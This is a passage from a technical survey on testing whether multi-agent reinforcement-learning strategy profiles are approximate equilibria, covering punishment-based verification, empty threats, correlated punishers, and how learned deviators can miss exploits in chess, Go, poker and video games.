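The calculation needs the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which the tester often doesn't know and has to learn by acting in a simulator. Bai and Jin (2020) proved in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* that a self-play algorithm can solve two-player zero-sum Markov games from a limited number of samples. The algorithm needs no expert opponent because it chooses both players' strategies.

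In one of Bai and Jin's methods, the two players first cooperate to explore the game. For each state in turn, the method rewards them only for reaching that state, so a single learner can control both players and find a way there. Once it has enough data about every state it can reach, the method estimates the game's transition probabilities and rewards, then solves the estimated game backwards from the last step. This takes polynomial time. Bai and Jin also give a method that needs fewer samples, but it repeatedly computes equilibria for which no fast algorithm is known.

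Jothimurugan and colleagues use a similar approach with simpler exploration. They assume that the simulator can restart from any state it has already visited. Their program tries every combination of actions many times in each state it has discovered, adds any new states to the list, and continues until none remain. Their procedure, VerifyNash, then works as follows:

1. Estimate the environment's transition probabilities. This happens only once, and the same estimate serves for every agent and every later candidate.
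2. For each agent j, add the candidate's memory, j's task progress and the deviation flag to the estimated environment.
3. Solve the resulting game by value iteration. This gives an estimate of Dⱼ(π) and a strategy for the coalition.
4. Compare the estimate with j's payoff under the candidate plus ε, less a small margin δ for estimation error.
5. Convert the coalition's strategy into a punishment strategy for each of its members.

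The candidate passes if every agent passes step 4, and VerifyNash then also returns the punishments.

The method therefore calculates the outcome of the competition between j and the coalition instead of training learners against each other. This avoids the circling that simultaneous learners show in matching pennies, but it limits the method to environments small enough to list every state. In a larger game, a tester would have to train the deviator and the punishers as neural networks, and either could be too weak. A weak deviator makes the gain look too small, while weak punishers make it look too large and may cause the tester to reject a candidate that better punishers would repair.

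### Four cars at an intersection

Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate the test with four cars at a crossroads. A blue, a green and an orange car travel from east to west, with the blue car in front. A black car travels from north to south. At each step, a car either moves forward or stays in place. Every car must avoid a collision, and each has its own task:

| Car | Task |
|---|---|
| Black | Cross before the green and orange cars |
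| Blue | Get across ahead of the black car, keeping a one-car gap to the cars behind |
| Green | Cross before the black car |
| Orange | Cross before the black car |

The four tasks can't all succeed, because the black car and the green car each have to cross before the other. In one candidate, the black car stays still and the blue, green and orange cars succeed. Three successes is the best possible total, but the black car's payoff is zero, so it has a strong incentive to deviate.

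The blue car has to stay a car length ahead of the two cars behind it. The black car can enter this gap, cross after the blue car and before the other two, and complete its task. It can choose when to do this, because the other cars follow the candidate until it deviates. After that, the other cars may do anything to stop it, even if they fail at their own tasks. Jothimurugan and colleagues found that nothing the other cars do can prevent the black car from improving its outcome, so VerifyNash rejects the candidate.

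The result depends on the gap. If the blue car doesn't have to stay ahead, it can wait in the middle of the intersection until the green and orange cars catch up. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that three cars can then reach their goals in equilibrium.

### Comparison with the frozen-opponent test

While the frozen-opponent test holds the others' strategies fixed, the punishment test measures what an agent can still gain if they respond in the most damaging way. In the ten-round dilemma, the two tests give these results for the agent with the most to gain:

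| Candidate profile | Gain against a frozen partner | Gain under the harshest punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 20 | 2 |
| Both cooperate until either one defects, then both defect | 2 | 2 |
| First always cooperates, second always defects | 10 | 10 |
| Both always defect | 0 | 0 |

The gain under punishment cannot exceed the gain against frozen opponents, because the punishers can always keep playing their candidate strategies. If both calculations are exact, a candidate that passes the frozen-opponent test also passes the punishment test. The reverse doesn't hold, as the first row shows. In the second row, the agents' strategies already punish defection, so the frozen-opponent test includes that punishment and the two results agree.

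No punishment can make the profile in the third row an equilibrium, because the first agent earns nothing and could earn 10 by defecting throughout, whatever its partner does. The most that an agent can guarantee itself in this way is its minimax payoff. A profile that gives an agent less than this can be an approximate equilibrium only if the shortfall is within the tolerance.

According to the folk theorem, a classic result about infinitely repeated games, any outcome that the players can reach together and that gives each of them more than its minimax payoff is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013, *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*). Minimax payoffs are therefore the main limit on what threats can support. The punishment test applies the same reasoning to a particular Markov game with a fixed number of steps, where timing also matters because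 the threat of punishment can't prevent a defection in the last round.

A pass applies to the candidate only if its agents punish deviations. If the agents are deployed as unconditional cooperators, each can still gain 20 by defecting. The frozen-opponent test is better for evaluating the agents as they are. The punishment test is more useful to a designer who can still change the agents and wants to know whether a desirable pattern of behavior can be made stable.

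The two also work well in sequence, because the tester can freeze the repaired profile and search for a profitable deviation from it. Jothimurugan and colleagues used Q-learning to run this test on the profiles their full method returned. Across five versions of the intersection task, the largest gain in success probability found for any car averaged at most 0.01.

### Whether the punishers would carry out the threat

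In the zero-sum game, the coalition aims only to lower j's payoff. Its members may therefore plan punishments that also hurt themselves, and may prefer not to carry them out if j deviates.

Suppose two agents divide four coins. The first can split them evenly or take three. The second can then accept the division or throw all four coins away. In the candidate profile, the first agent splits the coins evenly and the second accepts any division. Against this frozen partner, the first agent gains one coin by taking three. With the punishment attached, the second agent throws the coins away if the first takes three, so the first agent gains nothing by deviating and the candidate passes even at a tolerance of zero. But once the first agent has taken three coins, the second loses its own remaining coin by carrying out the threat. The first agent will take three if it expects the second to accept.

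Game theorists call this an empty threat. A Nash equilibrium can rest on one because the definition compares payoffs only from the start of the game, and the second agent never has to carry out its threat if the threat deters the first agent. In 1965, Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points the players would never reach by following them. The approximate version allows a gain of up to ε from deviating at each point. The strategies in the coin example don't meet this requirement for any ε below 1, because the second agent gains 1 by accepting after the first has taken three.

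In the ten-round dilemma, the pair that cooperates until either agent defects meets this stricter standard with ε = 2. Before any defection, an agent can gain at most 2, by defecting in the last round. After a defection, both agents defect in every remaining round. This punishment is an equilibrium of the remaining game, so neither agent can gain by deviating from it alone.

When punishing a deviation lowers the punishers' own payoffs, the designer of the punishment can try to make it worthwhile for them. Halpern and colleagues note that both the basic folk theorem and their own first construction use threats that may be empty. Their subgame-perfect version limits the length of the punishment so that players have no incentive to avoid carrying it out. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) instead adds a reward phase that gives the punishers a bonus, which makes up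 for their losses if they value the future enough.

The reward phase also solves a problem with random punishments. Other players can see which actions a punisher takes but not the probabilities behind them, so the punisher may favor the actions that suit it best. The construction therefore adjusts the punisher's later payoff according to the actions it took, to make it indifferent between the actions it is supposed to mix. This works only if all players know what each punisher did.

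These remedies work only if the game continues long enough after the punishment. If punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 a round for five rounds and the bonus is 0.5 a round, the punisher needs ten more rounds to recover its loss, even without discounting later payoffs. An episode in which each car crosses an intersection once may not have those later rounds. A tester could instead check the punishers directly by starting from the states that follow a deviation, fixing everyone else's punishing strategies, and training one punisher at a time to improve its own payoff. VerifyNash doesn't do this, and its guarantee covers only ε-Nash equilibrium, which can rest on empty threats.

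When punishing a deviation lowers the punishers' own rewards, how much this matters depends on who controls the agents. A designer who fixes all their strategies before deployment can make them punish anyway. If the agents keep learning, or have different owners, they may learn to ignore the deviation.

A threat that the agents always carry out can also greatly reduce their payoffs if one of them deviates by mistake. If one agent in the ten-round dilemma accidentally defects in the first round and both defect from then on, it earns 14 and its partner earns 9, instead of 30 each. A test based on equilibrium doesn't measure this loss, because it checks only whether an agent gains by deviating. Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *SLICR*, citing the work of Jothimurugan and colleagues as an example of focusing on rational equilibrium behavior and leaving out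 arbitrary or irrational opponents.

### Punishers who randomize separately

Treating the punishers as one player also assumes that they can coordinate their random choices without the deviator knowing the result, which may not be true.

Suppose one deviator and two punishers all act at the same time. The deviator chooses L or R, and each punisher chooses A or B. The deviator gets 0 if it chooses L and both punishers choose A, or if it chooses R and both choose B. Otherwise it gets 1. If the punishers can both see a coin toss that the deviator can't, they can both choose A on heads and B on tails, so the deviator gets ½ on average whatever it chooses. They can't push its average payoff any lower, because it can guarantee itself at least ½ by choosing L and R with equal probability.

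Now suppose that the punishers have to randomize separately. One plays A with probability p and the other with probability q. The deviator's expected payoffs are

L: 1 − pq

R: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

To hold the deviator below ¾, the punishers would need both pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) to exceed ¼. But their product is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most ¼ × ¼ = 1/16, so they can't both exceed ¼. The punishers do best by each playing A and B equally often, which holds the deviator to ¾.

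The deviator can guarantee itself ½ whether the punishers randomize together or separately. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) shows that this equality holds in general. The deviator's equilibrium payoff can still differ between the two cases because in an equilibrium it responds to the punishers' strategies. The minimax theorem implies that the order in which the sides commit to their strategies doesn't matter with two players, but it can matter when the punishers randomize separately. Here, responding to the punishers instead of committing first raises the deviator's payoff from ½ to ¾.

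Research on teams that face a common adversary treats correlated and separate randomization as two distinct problems. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) reduces the game to a two-player game when the team's choices are correlated. If each member can only randomize separately, the most the team can guarantee is its team-maxmin payoff. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) adds that this payoff rises to the value of the two-player game if the members can communicate enough to coordinate all their actions.

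The construction behind VerifyNash doesn't make this distinction. Jothimurugan and colleagues define each punishment strategy as a rule that gives one agent probabilities over its own actions, based on the history of play. But in the two-player game, the coalition may choose any probabilities over its members' joint actions. In the proof, they write that it is "easy to see" that every coalition strategy converts into separate punishment strategies that hold the deviator to the same payoff, and they mention no shared random signal. The history of play can't provide one, because the deviator sees it too. The game with L and R shows that the conversion can fail. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, 2023), a dissertation that includes this work, repeats the construction and the proof unchanged.

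This error can make VerifyNash accept a candidate it should reject. Suppose the agent first chooses between staying out, which succeeds with probability ½, and entering the game with L and R. In the candidate equilibrium, it stays out. VerifyNash calculates that a coalition can hold the agent to ½ if it enters, so it finds a gain of 0 and the candidate passes. But if the punishers randomize separately, the agent succeeds with probability ¾ by entering, and the true gain is ¼. That is far above the tolerance of 0.06 that Jothimurugan and colleagues used in their experiments.

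*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) shows how large this difference can be. In a one-shot game with n players, m actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, a team with shared signals can secure up to mⁿ⁻² times as much as the same team without them. For three players with two actions each, the maximum factor is 2. The game with L and R reaches it, since shared signals double the deviator's chance of getting 0, from ¼ to ½. With five players and ten actions each, the factor can be up to 1,000.

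In many games the problem doesn't arise. With two agents, there is only one punisher, so there is nothing to coordinate. In turn-based games, where the deviator and the coalition never act at the same step, Bai and Jin note that optimal strategies are deterministic, so the punishers don't need random signals. Jothimurugan and colleagues measured low gains from deviations against their returned profiles, which suggests that the problem had little effect in their driving tasks, although Q-learning might have missed better deviations.

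Calculating the best separate punishments directly is hard because the problem is non-convex and has no known fast solution. One algorithm that Basilico and colleagues examine would need more than 2⁸⁷ iterations to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 for two punishers with ten actions each. With shared signals, the problem becomes a linear program, a standard type of problem with fast solution methods, although the number of joint actions still grows exponentially with the number of punishers.

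A less demanding remedy is to convert the coalition's strategy into separate ones, for example by giving each punisher its marginal probabilities from the joint strategy, and then recalculate the deviator's best response. This is an ordinary single-agent problem in the environment that VerifyNash has already estimated. If the deviator's gain is still small enough, these separate punishments work. If it is too large, this conversion has failed, but other separate punishments might do better.

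The designer can also give the punishers a shared signal. For each possible deviator, all the other agents would share a secret random seed and use it to generate the same sequence of choices. Halpern and colleagues show that in infinitely repeated games the agents don't need to arrange this in advance. After a deviation, the punishers use public-key encryption to exchange a seed through their moves in the game. The deviator sees every move but can't work out the seed if its computing power is limited and the encryption is secure. The exchange takes several rounds, and the punishment starts only afterwards. This delay hardly matters in an infinitely repeated game with patient players, but a short game could end before the punishment begins.

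## When the learner misses a profitable deviation

In games too large to solve exactly, both tests rely on training to find the best deviation, and training can stop at a strategy that earns much less than a best response. A tester who finds no profitable deviation has to judge whether the profile has none or the learner missed one.

### From a measured gain to the true gain

Let g be the amount by which the learned deviator raises agent i's payoff. Its shortfall is the further amount that a best response would add, and η (eta) is a bound on that shortfall. Leaving sampling error aside, the case for passing a profile runs as follows:

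1. The learned deviator gains g.
2. A best response would earn at most η more than the learned deviator.
3. So no deviation gains more than g + η.

The true deviation gain therefore lies in the range

g ≤ Δᵢ(π) ≤ g + η

The left side holds for any strategy that the agent could play. If g exceeds the tolerance ε, the tester can reject the profile without knowing η. Passing the profile depends on the right side, so g + η must be at most ε for every agent.

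Suppose a Q-learner faces the unconditional cooperator in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and training ends when it has learned to defect only in the last two rounds. It earns 34 instead of 30, so g is 4 and the profile seems to pass at a tolerance of 5. A best response earns 50, which is 16 more than the learner earns, but nothing in the training record shows this shortfall.

Researchers who use learned deviators usually acknowledge the problem. Dewey and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues and *Mean-Field Diffuser* all describe their measurements as lower bounds. But showing that a strategy profile is an approximate equilibrium requires an upper bound on the gain from deviating, and a lower bound of 0.01 is compatible with any true gain of 0.01 or more.

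It is much easier to show that a shortfall is large than that it is small. If any strategy earns more than the learned deviator, the shortfall is at least the difference. For example, the electricity generator lost profit through retraining, so its shortfall was at least the profit it lost. To show that a shortfall is small, a tester needs an exact calculation or a proof that covers the learner.

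### Games where a best response is hard to compute

Fast exact methods can solve a Markov decision process with a modest number of states, but they do not apply when the opponent has hidden information, even in a small game.

Suppose the frozen opponent secretly picks one clause at random from a long list. Each clause mentions three different variables, as in "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". The deviator then declares each variable true or false, one at a time, and wins 1 if its declarations make the secret clause true and 0 otherwise. Because it can't see the clause, it can be certain of winning only if one set of declarations satisfies every clause on the list. Deciding whether such a set exists is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a fast method that solves every case.

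Suppose the agent's strategy in the candidate profile is to declare each variable true or false at random. It wins 7/8 of the time, because all three parts of a clause fail with probability 1/8. If some set of declarations satisfies every clause in the list, switching to it gains 1/8. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that it is NP-hard to distinguish lists that can be fully satisfied from lists on which no declarations win noticeably more than 7/8 of the time. So unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no fast learner can guarantee a shortfall below 1/8 in every game of this kind, and a fast tester with a tolerance of 0.05 couldn't reliably separate the profiles that pass from those that fail. Yet with 1,000 clauses and 200 variables, the game has only about 400,000 states.

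The general problem is even harder because a deviator may also receive clues as it plays. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding optimal play in a partially observable Markov decision process with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem in NP and, most theorists believe, much harder ones.

Seeing everything doesn't make checking easy if the rules are short but the list of states is enormous. For example, a short program might read n yes-or-no moves by the deviator and give a payoff of 1 if they solve a puzzle and 0 otherwise. The candidate strategy makes moves that don't solve it. If the puzzle has no solution, the profile is an exact equilibrium, and otherwise the deviation gain is 1. Anyone with a solution can prove that the profile fails by playing that solution. For some puzzles, every known way to prove that no solution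 exists takes far too long. Verifying such an equilibrium is coNP-hard. The fast check for one-shot games tries each of the deviator's alternatives in turn, which is impractical here because there are 2ⁿ of them.

These are worst cases, and most practical games are probably easier. *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on learning in zero-sum games with hidden information, gives its best-response learner a tenth as many training steps as the largest agent it tests. The paper argues that a best response against a fixed opponent is materially easier to find than an equilibrium. That is often true, but finding a best response can still be too hard for a particular learner and training budget.

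### Losing every game

Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program by AlphaZero's method, which combines self-play with tree search, then ran their learned search against versions saved at different stages of training. The search learned to beat the version from 50,000 training steps. It found no exploit against versions from 100,000 steps or more, and repeated runs gave similar results.

The full program was almost certainly still exploitable, even though the learned search found no profitable deviation. It could beat the chess engine Stockfish only up to level 5 out of 20, so a tester who used full-strength Stockfish as the deviator would almost certainly have won most games. Since the program wins and loses equally often against itself, the true gain from deviating was probably close to 0.5, the largest possible.

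The learner began with a randomly initialized network and lost every game. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it therefore had no signal for telling better moves from worse ones. The weaker version lost occasionally, which gave the learner some wins to learn from. Even against an opponent that moved at random, the search drew about 10% of its chess games. If it won the rest, and a draw counts as half a win, its average score was about 0.05 below that of a best response.

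Learning can also lead away from a profitable deviation. In the ten-round dilemma, suppose agent i always defects. Its partner also defects, but switches to cooperating for the last five rounds if agent i opens with cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate, defect. Always defecting earns agent i 10, while playing that opening and then defecting earns 2 + 25 = 27, so the deviation gain is 17.

A learner that moves at random plays the pattern about once in 32 episodes. But each cooperation immediately lowers its payoff by a point, so it may soon learn to defect. If it then defects except in the 5% of rounds when it moves at random, it plays the pattern only about once in 67,000 episodes, which makes it less likely to discover what cooperation would earn.

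Whether the learner finds a profitable deviation also depends on its settings. Dewey and colleagues had to use an unusually high learning rate to stop their exploiters from stalling. Timbers and colleagues found that the number of simulations per move had the greatest effect in their experiments on small card and dice games. They did no tuning for chess and Go, because one run occupied 68 specialized processors for a day. Testers most need a well-tuned learner in large games, where tuning is also least practical.

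Giving a search more options can even make its result worse, which could not happen if it always found a true best response. Timbers and colleagues point out that local best response sometimes won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet.

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) made over 7,000 training runs to study equilibrium learning. They varied several settings, including the entropy coefficient, which rewards a strategy for staying random. Values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, while widely used software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. The runs trained both sides at once, so the best values for a deviator may differ. *NashDreamer* removes the entropy bonus from its best-response learner, which lets the learner settle on a single best action but gives it less reason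 to explore.

### The weaknesses of Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker trained against a frozen copy and could query KataGo's network to predict its moves. It started from a random network, as in the chess experiment, but Wang and colleagues addressed the lack of early wins with a curriculum that began with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. They also trained the attacker to predict extra details, such as which player would own each point on the board, so that it could learn from games it lost.

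The first attacker won 99.9% of games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules that KataGo was trained to use. KataGo wins half its games against itself, so the gain in win probability was about 0.5. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

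Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The old attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. A new search, however, found a completely different weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, sometimes until the move before the capture. The results were:

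| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (repaired) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations (repaired) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million simulations (original) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million simulations (original) | 50 | 72% |

A tester who only replayed the old attacker would have found no weakness in the repaired program, even though the true gain from deviating was the largest possible. A changed profile therefore needs a new search. That search may take much more compute, since the second attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train, 109 times as many as the first.

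From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the attacker won none of 50 games against the newest network with 32 simulations per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 simulations per move, and 17.5% of 40 games with 100,000.

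A win rate of 47% counts as no deviation gain, because KataGo already wins half its games against itself. But the wins still relied on the ring attack, and the attacker lost even to human amateurs before this extra training. A player that could use the same attack and otherwise play like KataGo would probably win well over half its games. The measured gain of zero is therefore due as much to the attacker's weak ordinary play as to KataGo's resistance.

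In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three later defenses: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat all of them.

An exploit that is hard to find may be easy to use once it is known, so the effort spent finding a deviation is a poor guide to the effort needed to use it. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either weakness before. After studying the attacker's games, a Go expert on their team won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

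The learned search by Timbers and colleagues also beat their own Go program. It still won when the program searched more before each move, but the exploit took longer to find. The learned search kept playing until the board was almost full and won on the final count. Human players would remove the dead stones and give the program the win, but most Go simulators don't do this. Whether this counts as a profitable deviation depends on which payoffs the tester means to check. If the simulator's scoring is the real payoff, the profile is not an approximate equilibrium. If the scoring is a mistake, the tester should correct it and search again, since the learner may have settled on this exploit and missed others.

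### When an exploiter wins, and when it loses badly

In the dissertation *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026), Zihan Ding trained agents to play Street Fighter II by five methods for two-player games, and trained a sixth agent only against the game's built-in opponent. Ding then froze the best agent from each method and used PPO to train an exploiter against each. The exploiters won between 88% and 100% of games on average, depending on the method and on which side of the screen they played.

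Both sides control the same character, so an exploiter should win about half its games against an equilibrium strategy. The exploiters therefore gained at least 0.38. League training includes exploiters among an agent's training partners, but even after more than 600 million steps per side it produced agents that lost 94% of games. Human players also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks. These results show that none of the profiles was close to an equilibrium, even if the exploiters were far from best responses.

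Elsewhere in the dissertation, Ding uses exploiters trained with DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks, to argue that some agents are hard to exploit. In the Atari game Boxing, agents trained by simple self-play learned to hide in a corner. Ordinary opponents may never find them there, but once an exploiter did, it scored about 99. Against agents trained by Ding's own method, Nash-DQN, an exploiter's best smoothed average was −90. Ding takes scores of zero or below as showing that the agents can't be exploited.

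But a score of −90 mainly shows that the search failed. Boxing is symmetric and zero-sum, so an exploiter that copied the frozen agent's strategy would score 0 on average. The trained exploiter therefore fell at least 90 points short of a best response. In Pong, where the best average was −3.3, the shortfall was at least 3.3 by the same argument. Nash-DQN may be a better method, but these scores can't establish that. Ding also trained exploiters for 50,000 episodes instead of 10,000, and most of the agents remained hard to exploit. But if a learner still loses heavily after a longer run, its result is little evidence of what a competent exploiter could do.

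*NashDreamer* guards against this mistake by marking a search as failed if the best response earns less than the evaluated profile earns against itself. None of the results in its main comparison fail this test, and the paper infers from this that its budget is large enough. That inference is too strong, because a learner can pass the test with a gain of zero by copying the evaluated profile.

### More runs, different algorithms and better starting points

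Repeating the search helps if success depends on luck. Suppose each run has an independent chance p of finding a large deviation. Ten runs then all miss it with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. If p is 0.3, this is under 3%, so ten failures make such a p unlikely. But if p is 0.1, all ten runs still fail 35% of the time. *NashDreamer* uses ten seeds and takes the highest result rather than the average. This gives a stronger lower bound on the gain from deviating, provided that the selected deviation is re-evaluated on fresh episodes, but it doesn't give an upper bound on η.

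Extra seeds help much less when every run fails for the same reason, as in chess, where repeated runs all lacked early wins. Changing the algorithm is more likely to avoid a shared failure. *Mean-Field Diffuser* uses two learning algorithms and a one-step lookahead rule. The three results agree closely, but learners can agree because they all miss the same deviation.

The 97% agreement on most tasks may also be a poor measure of the deviators' gains if it compares their total payoffs. If a player earns 100 in the candidate equilibrium and 102 with the best learned deviation, a method that reaches 97% of the best learned payoff would earn 98.9 and find no gain.

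For chess, Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the learner's network on the candidate program's self-play games, so that it doesn't start by losing every game. A tester with access to the candidate's network could also copy it and keep the best strategy found, which prevents a result like the one in Boxing.

The dilemma with the secret pattern shows this disadvantage. A learner that starts by copying the candidate always defects, and with 5% random moves it will rarely find the pattern. One that starts by playing at random will find it within the first few dozen episodes. Wang and colleagues chose a random start partly for this reason, expecting it to reveal weaknesses instead of just producing a stronger Go player. Their curriculum lets a learner start at random without losing every game. But a weakness in an early version may be absent from the final one, and attacks on the earliest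 KataGo version they used did not transfer well to later versions.

If a plot of the gain against the training budget is still rising at the end, the search stopped too soon. *Mean-Field Diffuser* reports that its learners improved by less than 1% over their last 50 training iterations, so slightly longer runs probably wouldn't have changed the result. But a flat curve doesn't mean that a learner has reached a best response. In chess, the curve was flat because the learner never started to improve.

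The same ambiguity affects comparisons between candidates. Dewey and colleagues found that their exploiters earned less against later versions of Solly. The later versions may have had fewer weaknesses, or the remaining ones may have been harder for a small network with three layers of 64 units to learn. The distinction may not matter much against an opponent limited to the same methods and budget, but it matters for a claim about equilibrium, because the definition covers every strategy, however hard it is to find.

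### Planted weaknesses and exact answers

A tester can measure how well the learner searches by planting a known mistake in the frozen opponent, calculating how much a best response would gain from it, and running the same search as before. If the learner misses the planted mistake, its failure to find other weaknesses is weak evidence that none exist.

The tester can vary the length of the secret pattern to see roughly when the learner stops finding it. A learner that chooses at random plays a particular pattern of 10 two-way choices about once in 1,000 episodes, or about 100 times in 100,000 episodes. With 20 choices, the chance of playing the pattern even once in 100,000 episodes is about 9%. Ten such runs raise the chance to about 61%, but with 40 choices, the chance over ten runs is around one in a million.

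*AlphaExploitem* (2026), which studies how poker agents can profit from weak play, shows one way to score such tests. It calculates the exact best-response payoff against each deliberately weak opponent in two small poker games, Kuhn and Leduc, and reports the share of that payoff an agent earns. Some opponents appear only in the final evaluation. Holding some back is useful in equilibrium checks too, because a learner tuned until it finds every planted weakness may still miss others.

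Reporting the learner's gain as a share of the best possible gain makes results comparable across opponents, but the equilibrium tolerance is an absolute amount of payoff. A learner that finds 95% of a gain of 2 misses 0.1, while one that finds 80% of a gain of 0.1 misses 0.02. The tester should therefore record the shortfall in payoff. However, finding planted mistakes shows only that the learner can find similar mistakes. For example, testing a learner on early passes planted in KataGo would not have shown whether it could find the ring attack.

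In games where an exact best response can be computed, the tester can identify a frozen strategy's weaknesses with certainty. Until recently, researchers mostly used very small games for this. Leduc poker, for example, has 936 information states, the situations a player can tell apart. Computing an exact best response there takes 30 millionths of a second, while the learned search by Timbers and colleagues takes 150 seconds. Running the learned search in such games is still useful because comparing its result with the exact answer shows how much the learner missed. Against an agent trained with A2C, the search found gains totaling 4.46 out of a possible 4.78, so it missed 0.32.

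Rudolph and colleagues made exact calculations practical for five much larger games: a version of Liar's Dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have between 6 million and 27 million information states. OpenSpiel, a standard library, ran out of memory on all five, but their program computes a best response in 11 to 47 seconds on a 24-core processor. It stores players' sequences of actions instead of the full game tree and calculates payoffs as needed.

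The study uses the program to compare methods for finding equilibria, but a tester can also use it to check learned deviators. The tester freezes a strategy, trains a deviator against it and compares the deviator's payoff with the exact best-response payoff. This is especially convenient in 3×3 Dark Hex, one of the games, because the first player has a strategy that always wins. A best response in that seat therefore earns exactly 1 against any opponent, and a learned deviator's shortfall is 1 minus its average payoff.

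The results also show that one successful run is not enough to calibrate a learner. In Dark Hex, several configurations of PSRO, a method that repeatedly trains best responses, reached an exact equilibrium with some random seeds and failed with others.

Ding's dissertation checks a DQN exploiter against exact equilibria in two small random Markov games. The exploiter should score 0 against an exact equilibrium, but it scored −0.027 in the smaller game and −0.082 in the larger one, which has only six states, six actions per player and six steps. Ding calls these scores very close to zero, which is fair for comparison with agents against which the exploiter scores 0.3 or more. The shortfall matters more for the best agent in the larger game, against which the exploiter scored 0.017. If the exploiter missed as much there as it did against the exact equilibrium, the true gain was about 0.1, and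 the agent would seem to pass at a tolerance of 0.05 when it actually fails.

The shortfall against a flawed agent could also be larger. In a zero-sum game, every action an equilibrium strategy might use earns the same against an equilibrium opponent, so the learner only has to avoid bad actions. To exploit a flawed opponent, it has to find the particular actions that profit from the flaw. Calibration should therefore include strategies close to equilibrium but with known weaknesses, like the candidate the tester hopes to pass.

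Applying the measured shortfall to another game assumes that the learner finds profitable deviations about as easily in both games. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far more than any game with an exact answer. Even within Go, KataGo was about as strong as before with one rule about passing, but a successful attack took a hundred times as much training.

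## Which deviations the search covers

However well the learner trains, it can't find profitable deviations that the tester's setup doesn't allow. For example, a poker learner that may only bet the size of the pot will never discover that betting twice the pot wins more.

Let Φᵢ (phi) be the set of strategies that the search may try for agent i, including its current one. A perfect search of this set measures

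Δᵢ(π; Φᵢ) = max over πᵢ′ in Φᵢ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)

This can't exceed the deviation gain Δᵢ(π), because the maximum runs over fewer strategies. If it is at most ε for every agent, the profile is an ε-Φ-equilibrium. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) states this condition for agents who receive recommended actions. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) notes that a richer Φ gives a stronger equilibrium concept. A profile that passes with a small Φ may be far from a Nash equilibrium.

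### Poker with a short list of bets

No-limit hold'em can offer a player thousands of bet sizes. The exact best response to Lisý and Bowling's program with full card information could only fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything, the same four actions the program was designed for. It won only 0.09 big blinds per hand from the program.

Lisý and Bowling also ran local best response (LBR) against this program with 56 bet sizes, from 5% of the pot up to all the player's chips. Using these bets only in the last two rounds, LBR won 2.403 big blinds per hand. A perfect search of the short list of bets had won less than 4% of that amount, even though LBR is a cruder method. LBR still won 1.849 big blinds per hand with only folding, calling, the minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in, so most of the extra bets weren't necessary for a large gain.

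When an opponent makes a bet that isn't on the program's list of planned bets, the program responds as if the opponent had made the most similar bet on the list. If it treats a bet of twice the pot as a pot-sized bet, for example, it may call with hands that are too weak to call the larger bet. A tester that can only make bets on the list never triggers this mistake.

The extra bets mattered less for two older programs, Hyperborean 2013 and 2014, which saved memory by treating similar hands as identical. Even with only the bets these programs were designed to handle, LBR won more than 4.7 big blinds per hand from each. A tester usually won't know in advance which kind of weakness a candidate has, so the search should include actions that were absent from the candidate's training.

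### Why more bet sizes can find less

Adding options sometimes lowered LBR's winnings. These are its results against four competition programs, in big blinds per hand:

| Options for LBR | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1.048 | 0.721 | 0.522 | 0.407 |
| 56 bet sizes in all four rounds | 0.619 | 0.574 | 0.763 | 2.429 |
| 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds only | 5.062 | 4.675 | 3.763 | 3.302 |

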